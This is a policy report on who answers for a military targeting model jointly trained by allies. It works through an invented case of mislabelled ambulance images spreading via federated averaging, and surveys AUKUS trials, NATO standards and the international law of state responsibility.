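# Who answers for the behaviour of a model jointly trained by allied militaries

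## How several states train one model

A jointly trained military model is an AI system that two or more allied states train on their combined data, so that each can use it in its own weapons or intelligence work. This report uses one invented case to explain who answers for such a model. Three allied states, A, B and C, train a model to recognise vehicles in drone images. A contributes 60,000 images, B 30,000 and C 10,000. Some of C's images show ambulances that its staff have labelled as military trucks, and nobody notices the error. Later, one of A's drones, using the shared model, strikes an ambulance.

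The states and the strike are fictional, but governments have begun to plan this kind of work. In their *Joint Declaration of Intent* of August 2026, the UK and Ukraine say they will collaborate on "co-developed models" and "joint assurance". In this field, assurance means evidence that a system behaves as required. The declaration creates no legal obligations.

### What training does

A model like the one in the example is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, trained a network with 1,663,370 parameters just to read handwritten digits, and large language models have billions. Training sets these numbers. The computer feeds an image to the model, compares the model's answer with the label a person gave the image beforehand, and shifts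 the parameters slightly in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong. It repeats this for thousands of images, usually going through the whole set several times.

That procedure adjusts the parameters to match the labels even when the labels are wrong, so an ambulance labelled "military truck" makes the model more likely to classify ambulances as military trucks. A few wrong labels can do a lot of damage if they are all on one kind of object. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 images show ambulances, and C's staff mislabelled 600 of those. Then 60 percent of the ambulance labels are wrong, but an overall accuracy score would hardly change, because those 600 are only 0.6 percent of all labels.

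Models also go out of date when the season changes or an enemy fields new equipment. Armed forces then retrain them, starting from the current parameters and continuing on newer images. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025), Si Hammond of the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, describes a need to "train, and consistently retrain" models on classified data. Each retraining produces a new version with different parameters. In the example, A might test one version in spring and fly another in autumn, after C's ambulance images have been added to the training data.

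### Sharing data or sharing models

*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes the two arrangements open to the three states. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence sponsored the paper, and its authors come from IBM, two universities and the two governments' defence laboratories. It uses the example of a coalition of the United States, Britain and an imaginary country, Kish.

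In the data-sharing mode, the partners send their training data to whichever of them has enough computing power (the United States, in the illustration), and that partner trains one model on all of it. In the model-sharing mode, each partner keeps its data, trains its own model, and sends the model to a fusion server, which combines the models. The server in the illustration is also American, so the models still pass through one state. Verma and colleagues call both modes "federated learning", but the term usually covers only model sharing, and this report uses it in that sense from here on.

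States train a model together because data is scarce. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019), from the same US-UK programme, points out that coalition partners often hold different areas. They therefore photograph different things. Some evidence that joint training helps comes from an experiment on four US Department of Energy supercomputers, described in *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split a chemistry dataset by type of task, so that each site had its own speciality. Over eight rounds of joint training, the shared model's test loss, a measure of error, fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the model consistently beat every model that a single site had trained alone. The conditions were favourable, though, because the four machines belong to one department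 of one government and the dataset already had consistent labels.

The choice between the modes depends on secrecy and bandwidth. Barclay and colleagues mention slow satellite links that cannot carry large volumes of imagery. They also mention that a very sharp image shows an ally how good the camera is, and that a series of images may show where the camera is. Model sharing appeals mostly because it avoids sending the images. However, Kotevska and colleagues note that the updates a site sends out can still leak information about its data.

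Ukraine has built something between the two. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world* (2026) describes a platform on which foreign partners can train models on battlefield imagery "without direct access to sensitive databases". Partners bring their models to the data. The ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026) puts the collection at 5 million annotated frames of tanks, artillery, infantry and other targets. Every foreign model trained on it therefore depends on labels that somebody else checked.

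Verma and colleagues list several problems. In both modes, data quality varies, for instance because one partner stores low-resolution video and another high-resolution, and partners may use different names for the same thing. In model sharing, a partner may also have no examples of some class of object, or its mix of classes may differ greatly from the others', and partners with unequal computers may have to wait for one another. The partners also do not trust each other equally.

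Their remedy is a set of automatically generated rules. A relabelling rule converts each partner's vocabulary into one common list. An acceptance rule lets data in only if the source's trust score passes a threshold, and it can do so label by label, so A could take C's tanks and refuse C's ambulances. (Somebody would have to give each ally a score, which is an awkward thing to put in writing.)

Relabelling rules resolve differences in wording, but the fault in the example is a mistake of fact. C applied a valid label to the wrong vehicle, which a translation table can't detect. As Kotevska and colleagues write, "The same schema does not guarantee the same meaning." A table can even introduce the same fault. If C had written "medical lorry", and the common list had filed all lorries under "military truck", the pool would contain the same bad labels, but the error would belong to whoever drew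 up the list.

Verma and colleagues also give a test for whether a partner gains by accepting others' data. If Q is the number of distinct examples and ν (nu) the share of them that is wrong, the partner is better off when

```
Q_new × (1 − ν_new)  >  Q_old × (1 − ν_old)
```

Under this test, the partner should accept new data as long as it ends up with more correct examples than before. In the example, C contributes 600 bad labels, and we assume for simplicity that there are no other errors or duplicates. A and B have 90,000 good images between them, and adding C's raises the total to 99,400. By this measure they should accept, which is probably right for vehicles in general, but the model will be worse at ambulances. Verma and colleagues warn that the reasoning holds only while noise is low. It also uses a single noise rate for the whole dataset, so it cannot account for an error confined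 to one class.

In the data-sharing mode, a person or program outside C can open C's images and inspect them. In model sharing, the fusion server sends out its relabelling rules, and each partner's own software applies them locally. This protects C's secrets best, but it also means that only C can see that the vehicles labelled as trucks in its images are ambulances.

### One round of federated averaging

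The usual way of combining models is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues, a group at Google, devised for mobile phones. With three states in place of phones, one round goes like this:

1. The aggregator, a server that one of the states runs, sends the current model to A, B and C.
2. Each state trains that model further on its own images, typically for several passes.
3. Each state sends back its changed parameters. The aggregator also needs to know how many images each one used.
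4. The aggregator averages the three versions, parameter by parameter, and weights each state by its share of the images.
5. The average becomes the current model, and the next round starts from it.

For any single parameter, step 4 is

```
w_new = (n_A / n) × w_A  +  (n_B / n) × w_B  +  (n_C / n) × w_C
```

where `w_A` is the parameter's value after A's training, `n_A` is the number of A's images and `n` is the total, here 100,000. The weights are therefore 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because they add up to one, the aggregator can just as well average the updates, meaning the changes from the starting value, and add the result to the old parameter.

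Suppose that raising one parameter makes the model more likely to recognise an ambulance, though no real network is this simple. A's images push the parameter up by 0.2 and B's push it up by 0.1, while C's mislabelled ambulances push it down by 1.0.

```
0.6 × (+0.2)  +  0.3 × (+0.1)  +  0.1 × (−1.0)
   = 0.12 + 0.03 − 0.10
   = +0.05
```

If C had labelled its ambulances correctly and sent +0.15, the average would have been +0.165. So C, with a tenth of the images, cancelled about 70 percent of that movement. The weighting reduces C's update to a tenth of its size but doesn't limit how large that update can be in the first place.

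An aggregator that saw −1.0 next to +0.2 and +0.1 might well be suspicious. It would have no easy way to settle the matter. C may be the only partner with snow, or with that make of vehicle, and then an unusual update is just what the others wanted from C. McMahan and colleagues built their method for participants whose data are unlike one another, and they put participants who send corrupted updates outside the scope of their paper. (Experimenters have since corrupted updates on purpose, and partners can mask their updates so that the aggregator sees only the sum; both come up later.)

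The weights can also be wrong, because an aggregator that never sees the images cannot count them. Unless it has another check, it must rely on C's report for `n_C`. If C reported 60,000 instead of 10,000, by fraud or by mistake, the weights would become 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the same three updates would average to −0.30, moving the parameter in the wrong direction.

After the round, very little remains to show which state contributed what. Updates of +0.05 from each of the three states would give the same total as the mixture above. This suited phones, where McMahan and colleagues wanted to protect the privacy of people typing messages. They write that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", and that the algorithm does not need to identify who sent them. Allied states that may one day have to explain a strike need nearly the opposite. Barclay and colleagues want a permanent record of the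 combining algorithm, the weights, the rules that decided how much of each partner's model to use, and the order in which the models were added, since the order can change the result. A coalition that adopts the phone design unchanged will not keep that record.

Averaging also works reliably only when the models share a starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-reading models on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged each pair. The average performed badly when the two models had started from different random numbers, but it did better than either model on the full training set when they had started from the same ones. The partners therefore have to agree on a starting model, which they now rarely make themselves. Kotevska and colleagues report that Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three NNSA laboratories in the Sandia article, evaluated their joint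 training on versions of Meta's Llama models.

### Whose choices end up in the model

Several parties besides A, B and C as governments have by now had a hand in what the drone reports.

| Party | In the example | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Data owners | A, B and C | Which images go in, and from which places and cameras |
| Labellers | Soldiers, civil servants or contractors in each state | What each image counts as |
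| Aggregator | Whichever state runs the server | The weights, the common list of labels, the rules for accepting a contribution |
| Supplier of the base model | A company or laboratory, perhaps from outside the alliance | The parameters before the first round |
| Operating state | A | Which version to use, how to test it, how sure the model must be before it reports a target, whether a person checks |

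One state can have several of these roles. A owns most of the data, flies the drone and may well run the server. The labellers may not be state employees, and C might struggle to say which of them handled a given picture. For this reason, the record Barclay and colleagues propose has entries for the labelling staff and the staff who combined the models, as well as for the data and the algorithms.

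More than one of these parties could have prevented the strike. C could have had a second person check the labels. The aggregator could have tested each incoming model on a few hundred ambulance images before averaging it in, and A could have done the same with the finished version. Each party's obligations depend on what they had agreed beforehand. Even the three American laboratories, which answer to one government, first signed a memorandum of understanding on data management and the transfer of weights, as Sandia Lab News reports.

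### Accountability, provenance and assurance

People who ask who is responsible for such a model tend to be asking about accountability, provenance and assurance at once. Accountability concerns who must answer for harm legally, politically and financially. Provenance is the record of where data, updates and model versions came from and who changed them. Assurance is evidence, good enough to rely on, that the model does what it should. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI in defence make roughly the same distinction, with separate principles for clear human responsibility, traceability, and testing and assurance over a system's whole life.

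Answering one of these questions may not settle the others. Suppose the three states keep perfect records, and an investigator finds the 600 images and the contractor in C who labelled them. That would not settle whether A, which fired, or C, which supplied the error, owes anything to the people in the ambulance. Even without any records, A may have to answer for the strike simply because the drone was A's. Assurance can also fail when the records are complete and liability is clear. For example, A might have tested the model thoroughly on its own images and found it excellent, but had hardly any ambulances in the test.

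A record of ingredients also cannot show which contribution made the model mistake an ambulance for a truck. Finding that out requires further work on the model itself. Barclay and colleagues borrow two terms from the food trade, where "tracing" runs backwards from a product to its sources and "tracking" runs forwards from a source to every product that contains it. Tracing from the drone gives all three states as candidates, because all three contributed to every version of the model. Tracking is easier and, on the day after the strike, more urgent. It would show that B has the same version, and that B's analysts may have been counting ambulances as military trucks in their intelligence reports.

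## What allied trials have done and what NATO standards cover

The closest real counterparts to A, B and C are Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pillar II of their AUKUS partnership covers military technology other than nuclear-powered submarines. Since 2023 the three armed forces have used it to build, retrain and exchange AI models that find targets. Most public information about this work comes from the governments' press offices, which describe the aircraft in detail but say little about the test results.

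### Upavon, April 2023

The first trial took place at Upavon, an airfield in southern England. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), more than 70 military staff, civil servants and contractors took part. Teams from the three countries jointly built machine-learning models and flew them on British and Australian drones. They tested whether the models could identify targets, including a Challenger 2 tank, a hired self-propelled gun and an old Eastern Bloc infantry carrier. During the trial, the teams added new targets to the models and shared the updated versions among the three forces.

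A mixed group therefore did the training and retraining. The ministry lists seven government bodies and four suppliers but does not say which of them provided images or labels.

The governments say that the retraining happened "in flight", which could mean that a computer on the drone changed the parameters or that a team on the ground trained a new version and sent it up by radio. If a drone changes its own parameters, each aircraft can end up with a version that nobody else has, and a crash may destroy the only copy. A ground team has a file that it can test and store. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) describes retraining "at the edge", meaning on equipment close to the sensors, and the US Department of War's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial* calls it "collaborative", but either method would fit these descriptions.

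The American officials also write that the three militaries share "the underpinning data". The Upavon trial was therefore closer to the data-sharing mode that Verma and colleagues describe than to federated learning. The partners could have checked each other's images for bad labels, but none of the governments reports that anyone did.

They also did not publish a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison of the models before and after retraining. The Upavon trial is good evidence that three states can alter and swap a working model during a mission, but not that the altered model was better. Neural networks often get worse at earlier tasks when they learn new ones, so a model retrained to recognise the gun hired for the trial might have become less reliable on tanks. Only repeating the earlier tests would have shown whether it had.

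### Project Convergence, 2024

In 2024 the three states moved on to simulated strikes at the US Army's Project Convergence exercises. *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems*, in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, describes one in which a British RedKite drone detected the opposing force, using software that adjusted to the data as it came in. Another drone took detailed pictures to confirm the find. The information went to an operations centre, where a uniformed "AI officer" oversaw the decision, and an Australian XT-8 drone then carried out the simulated strike.

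An "AUKUS AI team", as the UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* calls it, retrained the models and loaded them onto the drones. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) places the team on the ground, so people, not the aircraft, seem to have done the retraining in this trial.

If the strike had been real and the target an ambulance, it would have been hard even to identify the operating state, because Britain used the model to find the target and Australia attacked it. No official account gives the AI officer's nationality or explains whose orders the officer was following. The officer checked a single detection, which was useful if the confirming pictures were sharp enough to show a red cross. But rejecting one false detection does not fix the model, which will make the same mistake on the next flight unless somebody reports it to the team that trains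 it.

Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, told Inside Unmanned Systems that each nation used to build its own models from its own data for its own aircraft. She said the new process allows "any combinations of datasets, models, algorithms and platforms" across the three nations. If each nation offered one of each, there would be 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, only three of them wholly national. Testing one combination doesn't establish how another will behave, because a model that works with one drone's camera may do badly with a different one.

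Sablon also gave the only hard number in the official accounts of the trial, saying that the partners could collect data, train, test and adapt to an unexpected threat in under ten hours. Sablon did not break the figure down, so it is unclear how long the testing took. The British government reports "significant improvements" since Upavon but does not quantify them.

The three states signed the Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies Project Arrangement for this work in 2024. When a British member of Parliament later asked for its full scope, Luke Pollard, a defence minister, replied on 10 June 2026 that it covers joint development, evaluating and improving the systems' dependability, and interoperability between the three forces' systems (UK Ministry of Defence, *AUKUS*, 2026). Pollard did not mention what happens when a jointly developed system goes wrong, though the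 arrangement itself may well cover this.

### The sonobuoy algorithms

AUKUS's submarine-hunting software is closer to everyday use than its drone models. All three countries fly the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys, floating microphones that listen for submarines. In December 2023, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, or Dstl (2023), announced that UK algorithms had processed data aboard American patrol aircraft for the first time. A US official, Michael Horowitz, later described a "trilateral algorithm" that lets each country process data from the others' buoys and was moving into the P-8 programme. Even close allies guard such data because it reveals what a country can hear, where its buoys are and which vessels it is following, according to the report reposted by the Australian Naval Institute.

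An Australian crew flew the jointly developed models during Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025. The Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025) says that all three countries developed the models and that a branch of the Australian navy led the final, accelerated stage. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who led the responsible-AI work, called the system "a helper, not a decider".

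The UK helped to build the algorithms but had not flown them on its own P-8s. When asked in June 2026, Pollard said the UK planned to do so in the future and was already receiving data and lessons from its partners' flights (UK Ministry of Defence, *Boeing P-8*, 2026). A mistake that began in British data could therefore appear first on an Australian screen, and the Australian operators who noticed it would need a way to report it to London.

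This is also the only AUKUS project for which an official has described how performance was measured. Michael Moore, the Australian project lead, said the team "tested new iterations of these algorithms against each other" during the exercise, after earlier tests at a US Navy exercise in March. This is a sensible way to choose between versions, because the navies know where their own submarines are during an exercise and can score each version's answers. But if two versions learned from the same recordings and both miss the same quiet submarine, comparing them will not reveal the problem. The department did not publish the scores.

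At the same exercise, AUKUS forces used AI on drones, land vehicles and vessels to find and delay an amphibious landing, with simulated strikes. The Australian Department of Defence says in its list of Pillar II activities that the military headquarters directed the operation, but does not say there who trained the models.

### Soldiers as trainers: the 2026 experiment

The British Army's Warfighting Experiment on Salisbury Plain in March 2026 is the best evidence so far of who does the training. Australian, American and British soldiers used swarms of up to six drones to search woodland. The drones divided up the area, scanned it and sent pictures to a soldier's handheld device. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) writes that repeated cycles of "identification and confirmation" improved the models. An Irish Guards drone pilot said in the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026)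 that the soldiers had put in "a significant number of images of battlefield items" and called it "a mammoth task".

The labellers included the drone operators, who were working through nearly three weeks of rain. They may label very well, because a soldier who has seen a vehicle up close knows more about it than a contractor looking at a photograph. But a soldier who confirms a wrong identification would add a wrong label to the training data, and neither army's account mentions a second person checking. Errors like C's 600 ambulances could enter a shared model this way, even if no one was careless for more than a few seconds at a time.

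Hing-Wah Kwok, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, told the department that the partners could retrain models in the field and "rapidly interchange" them "through common standards". Kwok did not name the standards. The tool for this is probably the "AUKUS AI Toolbox", software for training, retraining and sharing models. *AUKUS* (2026), a UK Ministry of Defence written answer of 2 June, reports that early versions of the toolbox went through trials at the Army experiment.

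Each country kept its own server for sharing information. A British swarm sent its findings to a British server, which passed them to the American and Australian ones. The three nations spent the last week taking turns at real missions to test how well this worked. They also used the missions to assess the operators and the drones' technical limits, but neither army published the results. The British Army says that getting three countries to agree on a swarm's rules was a key part of the experiment. It also says that people remain responsible for what a swarm does, but doesn't specify which people, or in which country.

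*Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), published this month by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), makes a related complaint about Pillar II as a whole. In it, Bryce Barros argues that the partners should judge success by performance against agreed operational requirements and by time to first fielding, rather than by the number of demonstrations. Barros is concerned with getting equipment to troops, but the same requirements would also help with accountability, because an investigator can't easily call a model faulty if the partners never agreed how well it had to perform.

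### Joint training and common products

Many allied AI projects involve no joint training, and they raise different questions. A simple test for joint training is whether one state's contribution changes the parameters of a model that another state's forces rely on.

Remote control does not meet this test, because an operator who steers an ally's vessel does not retrain it. In October 2024, operators in the United States and Australia each steered vessels off the other country's coast, according to the Australian Department of Defence's list of activities. That takes a good deal of trust, but no retraining. *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* (Singsit, 2026) describes the October 2026 AUKUS demonstration off Southern California as a test of autonomous and crewed systems, which need not have involved a shared model either.

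NATO's Maven Smart System is a common product that connects command systems across NATO and lets staff run AI models on their data. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026) reports that the system was completed on 22 June 2026 and can run any model, including ones from France's Mistral AI and America's Meta. Those companies trained their models before NATO installed them. If one of the models misreads a report, the questions of responsibility concern the supplier, the contract and the headquarters that relied on the model. Those questions would change if NATO began training the models on its staff's corrections, because an analyst in one country could then alter what a headquarters in another sees. The published description of Maven doesn't include such training.

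NATO also supports companies that sell federated learning. Its Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA) funds small firms and gives them access to test centres. In December 2024 the Swedish company Scaleout (2024) announced that DIANA had chosen its project for keeping aerial reconnaissance models up to date. Scaleout's brochure *Sovereign Edge AI* (2026) advertises "federated training running across multiple nodes" in live exercises with real drone video. A node can be a laptop or a command vehicle, so all of them may have belonged to one army. That would show that the software runs in the field, but training a model across allies who distrust each other's data is harder than training it across several vehicles under one commander.

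Scaleout was also not among the 15 firms from the 2025 group that DIANA took into its second phase, according to the list in Soldier Systems Daily. It has since partnered with another DIANA company, AI Verse, to combine federated learning with synthetic images, as Defence Blog reports in *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat*. The software that generates synthetic images also labels them, which removes the risk of a tired soldier labelling them wrongly. But using them adds a supplier whose assumptions, such as what an ambulance looks like, end up in every participant's model.

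Ukraine's platform for training on battlefield imagery fits neither group well. Its foreign partners do not contribute to each other's models, so a bad Danish update, for example, could not spoil a British model. But a wrong Ukrainian label could spoil every model trained on it, which would put Ukraine in C's position towards many states at once. Much depends on the terms, especially whether partners may inspect samples and whether Ukraine must tell them when it corrects a label.

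### How a NATO standard comes about

AUKUS is a small group whose members know each other well. An arrangement among many allies would need written rules, which NATO usually sets through standardization agreements, or STANAGs. Military Times notes that NATO has hundreds of them, on matters such as air defence and data formats. Others cover procedures and training, including how forces train for rules of engagement.

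A STANAG starts with a need, such as getting two armies' equipment to exchange messages. A senior NATO committee approves the task, and a working group of national experts drafts the text. The technical content is usually in a separate publication, and the STANAG itself is a short agreement to use it.

NATO then sends the draft to the member states for ratification. Each state replies that it accepts the standard, accepts it with reservations, or does not accept it. A reservation identifies a part that the state will not apply or will apply only within limits. When enough states have ratified, the NATO Standardization Office formally issues (promulgates) the standard for use. The agreement does not bind a state that has not ratified it. A state that has ratified must still write the standard into its own orders, manuals and purchase contracts, and states do this at very different speeds.

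The last step is testing. Manufacturers and national laboratories check equipment against the standard, and engineers from many countries connect their systems at CWIX, a yearly interoperability exercise, to find out what fails. NATO has no general inspectorate that visits armies to check whether they comply.

So even when all three states have ratified a standard, they may not all be applying it in full. In the example, A might apply all of it, B might have a reservation on the awkward part, and C might have ratified it last year and not yet changed any of its contracts. Australia is not a NATO member and does not ratify the standards, though it can adopt them.

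### Standards for interfaces

The existing standards closest to this problem cover connections and formats. One of them, STANAG 4586, specifies the messages that pass between a drone and its control station, so that one country's station can work with another's drone. Software called a vehicle-specific module translates between these messages and the manufacturer's own format. The standard has five levels of interoperability, which range from an ally receiving the drone's information indirectly, through someone else's system, to an ally controlling the whole flight, including launch and recovery.

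With this standard, B's soldiers could take over A's drone in mid-flight and see its pictures on their own screens. The handover and the video feed would work just as well, and detection reports would still be in the right format, even if the drone's recognition model mistook every ambulance for a truck.

STANAG 4774 and STANAG 4778 cover security labels, which show how secret something is and who may see it. These are different from the labels used in training. STANAG 4774 sets a format for security labels that any ally's computer can read, with separate entries for the policy that applies, the classification and any further restrictions, such as a list of countries. STANAG 4778 describes how to bind the label to the data. The binding can include a digital signature, which lets a computer detect whether anyone has swapped the label or altered the file.

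Both would be useful for joint training. C could mark its update as secret and releasable only to A and B, and A's computer would refuse to pass it on to a fourth state. The binding would also reveal tampering in transit. It would not reveal that C had trained the update on mislabelled ambulances, because A would receive exactly the file C sent. If A's images are secret, B's are restricted and C's are unclassified, the partners would still have to decide how secret the averaged model is before labelling it.

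Newer agreements follow the same pattern. In March 2026 the United States and the UK signed a declaration on common data standards for counter-drone systems. In *US, UK set joint counter-drone technology standards*, Scher (2026) presents this as a way to connect equipment that doesn't work together. Such standards suit formats because a format has a clear right answer, so an engineer can send a message, check the reply and record a pass or a fail. The result stays valid until someone changes the software.

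Learned behaviour requires a statistical test. Suppose the three states want to be 95 percent confident that the model mistakes fewer than one ambulance in a hundred for a truck. If its true error rate were exactly one in a hundred, the chance of it getting n ambulance images right in a row would be

```
0.99^n
```

This falls below 5 percent only when n reaches 299. The partners would therefore need 299 different, correctly labelled ambulance images, and the model would have to get every one right. The images must also resemble what the drones will meet, because a perfect score on ambulances in summer is weak evidence of how well the model will recognise them in snow.

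The result applies to one version of the model, so the partners have to run the test again after each retraining. In Sablon's ten-hour cycle, that could mean twice a day. A computer can run the test in a few minutes, but finding enough new pictures of the right vehicles in the right weather takes much longer. If the partners reuse the old pictures too often, they will tend to pick versions that happen to do well on those pictures.

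### NATO's principles and its certification standard

NATO has begun to deal with AI more directly, mainly through its six 2021 principles: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. It set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, with one nominee from each member state, to put them into practice. On 7 February 2023 the board started work on a certification standard for responsible AI, which it planned to complete by the end of that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023).

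The board's terms describe it as a process standard, which sets out steps an organisation must take, such as testing a system and recording the results. An organisation can take all the steps and still end up with a poor model. Certification of this kind might not have revealed a shortage of ambulances in A's tests.

The terms also require NATO's own bodies to comply with the standard once the board issues it, and the people who run their AI projects regularly assess themselves against the principles. Member states may choose whether to use the board's material, yet they own most of the weapons and would own most of the data in a joint model. A voluntary scheme could still help if C's partners made certification a condition for accepting its updates, since certification would then be an obligation among the three.

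### Lynch's warning

In May 2026 Major General Paul Lynch, NATO's deputy assistant secretary general for intelligence, told an intelligence conference in Colorado that the alliance needed common rules for AI within about three years. Breaking Defense reports his example in *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel*. Two member states each train a model on their own imagery, using their own labelling conventions, and then send a NATO commander contradictory intelligence reports. Lynch asked which report the commander should use, and on what basis.

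Lynch proposed agreed standards for how states train and document models, how they mark AI-generated products, and how confident a model must be before anyone acts on its output. Lynch listed "common AI model documentation" among the needs, which Military Times paraphrased as a call for one common AI model. The direct quotation is more reliable and better fits Lynch's example, in which the two states keep separate models and the commander lacks the information to compare them. Lynch was asking for common documentation in May 2026, so the allies very probably did not have it yet.

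Joint training would remove the contradiction in Lynch's example but could create a worse problem. If A and B use the same model, their reports will tend to agree, including when both are wrong. For example, A's drone might report a column of military trucks, and B's analysts might find the same trucks in their own pictures. The commander would then believe that two allies had independently confirmed the target, even though both reports rest on C's 600 labels. Good documentation would show the commander that both reports came from one model and are much weaker evidence than reports from two independent sources.

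### What a standard for model updates would contain

The fields below are inferred from the trials and the invented example, and NATO has not proposed them. They belong to a form that each partner is assumed to complete and attach to every update it sends.

| Field | What the contributing state enters | How another partner could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model it started from, the training round, and a digital fingerprint of the file | Recalculate the fingerprint |
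| Sender | The state and the office that approved the release | Verify a digital signature |
| Data | Number of images in each class, with region, season and type of sensor | Mostly on trust |
| Labels | The definition of each class, who labelled, and how many labels a second person checked | Inspect a sample, if the state allows it |
| Training | Software, settings and number of passes through the data | Repeat the training, which requires the data |
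| Test results | Errors in each class on a test set that the partners share | Run the same test |
| Limits | Conditions without tests, uses that the state forbids, and the security label | Compare with the data and test fields |
| Faults | Whom to contact, and how soon the state must report an error it discovers | Only by experience |

The software industry already has signatures and inventories of a model's ingredients, and a NATO standard could use them for the version and sender fields.

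Most of the entries on the form would not have stopped the strike. C believed its labels, so it would have reported 600 more military trucks than it had and 600 fewer ambulances, and those numbers would have looked ordinary to A and B. The entry for second checks might have made A and B hesitate if it had read "none". The test results are the most likely place for the fault to show, provided the shared test set had enough ambulances and somebody other than C had labelled them.

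The fault field matters most after the strike. If C's staff discover the error in June, a duty to report it within, say, 24 hours lets B stop using the model before its analysts misread another convoy. None of the official AUKUS accounts mentions such a duty.

States would probably object most to the data field. A list of regions, seasons and sensors shows an ally where a country has collected images and which vehicles it has never managed to photograph. C could ratify the standard with a reservation on that field and leave it blank. C would have less reason to refuse the shared test, because A and B can run it on C's update without seeing any of C's images.

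## State responsibility when several states shaped the model

Better standards might have prevented the strike on the ambulance, but international law determines who owes anything to the people inside it. No treaty deals specifically with jointly trained models, so lawyers start from the general rules on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set these out in 2001 in 59 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even if they have signed nothing.

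### What counts as a wrongful act

A state commits an internationally wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Conduct is attributable to a state when the law treats it as the state's own. Both attribution and breach are required. If an off-duty soldier of state A robs a shop, the robbery is normally not attributable to A. If A's forces attack a real military target after careful checks and a nearby civilian dies, the attack is attributable to A but may have been lawful.

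The obligations come from other rules, here mostly international humanitarian law, the law of war. Under the principle of distinction, forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. The principle of precaution requires them to do everything feasible to verify a target first. They must also spare ambulances, unless someone is using them to harm the enemy.

Harm is not one of the two conditions. Boutin (2023), in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that a state can be responsible for a breach that injured nobody, and that damage without a breach does not make it responsible. This helps C, because no rule of international law forbids putting the wrong label on a photograph. Anyone who wants to hold C responsible must find some other rule that C broke by mislabelling it.

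### The articles that matter here

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the conduct of the state. Armed forces are an organ, so A answers for what its drone crew and commanders do, even if they exceed their orders. C likewise answers for the soldiers and civil servants who labelled its images, and probably for a contractor who labelled them on its instructions. Attribution is therefore fairly easy, but the partners answer for separate conduct, A for the strike and C for the labelling.

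Article 6 covers organs that one state lends to another. Suppose C sends a labelling unit to A's training centre. If the unit works for A's purposes and under A's exclusive direction and control, its mistakes count as A's conduct. If it still takes orders from C, they count as C's. The commission's example was the Privy Council in London, which has heard final appeals for other Commonwealth countries. Soldiers in a mixed group like the "AUKUS AI team" of 2024 usually stay under national command, so Article 6 would seldom apply to them. The article also covers only people and offices, so it does not apply when a state hands over a model update.

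Under Article 16, C would be responsible for aiding A if it knew the circumstances of A's wrongful act and the same act would have been wrongful for C. In its commentary, the commission added that the helping state must have intended to facilitate the wrongful conduct. The help must also have contributed significantly to the act, though it need not have been essential. C would then answer only for its help, not for the whole strike.

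Article 31 requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury it caused. It must restore things as they were, pay for what it cannot restore, and where necessary acknowledge the wrong or apologise. The commission saw no general basis for reducing reparation because a state's conduct was only one of several causes, unless the victim was partly at fault or part of the injury can be traced separately to another cause.

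Article 47 applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, as two states might be for a joint air strike. The injured state may then claim against any of them, but it may not recover more than it lost. Article 47 does not cover A's strike and C's labelling because they are separate acts at different times, so each state answers only for any breach of its own.

### Whether AI leaves a gap

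Many writers on military AI fear a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004. They worry that a learning machine may do something its makers could not predict and its operators could not control, so that nobody can fairly be blamed. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that this may be a problem for individual guilt but poses no special problem for state responsibility.

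Pacholska imagines a military base with an automatic defence system that picks out people who carry weapons and ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack approach with machetes. In one version, the commander asks human sentries for confirmation, they wrongly confirm hostile intent, and the commander opens fire. In the other, a fully autonomous system fires. In this second version, the state is responsible because the commander, an organ of the state, used a weapon that left out a feasible check, so a court does not have to decide what the machine "intended".

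The version with the sentries is harder. If the commander did everything feasible and made an honest and reasonable mistake, the attack may not have breached the principle of distinction, in which case no state is responsible. Pacholska accepts that this is a gap but attributes it to the law of war, because the gap would be just as large if a lookout with binoculars had supplied the wrong information.

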